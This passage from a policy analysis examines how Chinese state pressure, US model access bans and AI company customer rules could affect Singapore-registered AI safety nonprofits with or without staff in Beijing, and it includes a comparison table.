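The authorities can restrict the travel of a nonprofit's staff, as they did with Manus's founders, even if no sale or controlled technology is involved. Police can also question employees in Beijing or search an office there, and officials can warn a university not to cooperate with the group. The authorities may also be able to pressure staff who never return to the mainland through relatives there, though such pressure rarely leaves a public record.

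There is little evidence of wider travel limits on AI researchers. Gunja Gargeshwari, an executive at the Israeli data company Bright Data, told Ang that researchers at some of his Chinese customers cannot leave the country without telling the government, which he said is why those companies need local employees in Singapore. The remark is secondhand, the companies are unnamed, and telling the government is a lighter requirement than getting its permission. But the remark is consistent with the travel rules at Chinese state universities and laboratories.

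Chinese officials have discussed making it a national security offence to leak or steal proprietary Chinese AI technology, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Silicon Curtain*, which cites Reuters. If they go ahead, the effect on safety groups would depend on the details, but a laboratory employee who gave an outside evaluator unpublished evidence of a dangerous model could face far more serious consequences than dismissal, wherever the evaluator was registered.

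### American limits and doubts

Singapore groups also depend on decisions in Washington. Ang reports that in June 2026 the US government barred non-Americans from using Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic. Lawfare describes a Commerce Department ban on Fable 5, another Anthropic model, and says the department's later reversal did not restore trust among users abroad. A Singapore nonprofit that compared American and Chinese models could have lost half its material overnight. The American ban was stricter in this respect than China's draft, which lets foreigners use Chinese models through an API.

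AI companies also restrict who can use their models. Anthropic announced in September 2025 that it would refuse service to organizations under Chinese control wherever they operate, including companies more than half owned by Chinese firms. The ownership test is hard to apply to a guarantee company, which has no owners, but Anthropic could still see a Singapore nonprofit as under Chinese control if all its directors live in Beijing. A company may also choose testers individually for its most capable models, as Anthropic did with an early version of Mythos.

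The Benchmark investigation is also a warning about funding. American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI would not normally cover a charitable grant, but a cautious foundation may avoid any recipient it would have to explain to Congress or the press. AI Governance Exchange gave independence from both governments as its reason for choosing Singapore, but a group has to demonstrate that independence through its staff, funders and handling of information.

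### Staff in Beijing or none

A group like Concordia AI, with staff in Beijing, and a Singapore group with none would face these pressures very differently.

| | Staff in Beijing | No mainland staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Travel | Officials can stop employees from leaving | The risk arises when employees visit the mainland |
| Offices and records | Police can search them and freeze accounts | Nothing in the mainland to search |
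| Export controls | May apply to tools sent to colleagues in Singapore | Apply to what mainland partners send |
| Contact with Chinese laboratories | Regular and in person | Mostly public models, APIs and visitors |
| Restricted American models | Harder to get, because of doubts about who could use them | Easier, though bans on foreigners still apply |
| If Beijing objects to the work | The group may have to stop or leave its mainland staff exposed | The group can continue but may lose Chinese partners and guests |

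Even if an offshore group has no mainland staff, Beijing can still pressure mainland guests at its workshops and directors with relatives in China. A director with Chinese citizenship and parents in Wuhan may be more vulnerable than a foreign employee who spends two years in Beijing.

A group with staff in Beijing and Singapore could reduce its exposure by separating their work. The Beijing team would use only public models, while the Singapore team would keep any confidential access to American models and would not ask for unreleased Chinese material. This would address the export rules and some American doubts, but the two teams could no longer check each other's most sensitive results. It would not protect anyone from exit bans, so a director who wanted to be sure of getting back to Singapore would have to avoid visiting Beijing during a dispute, which Manus's founders did not do.
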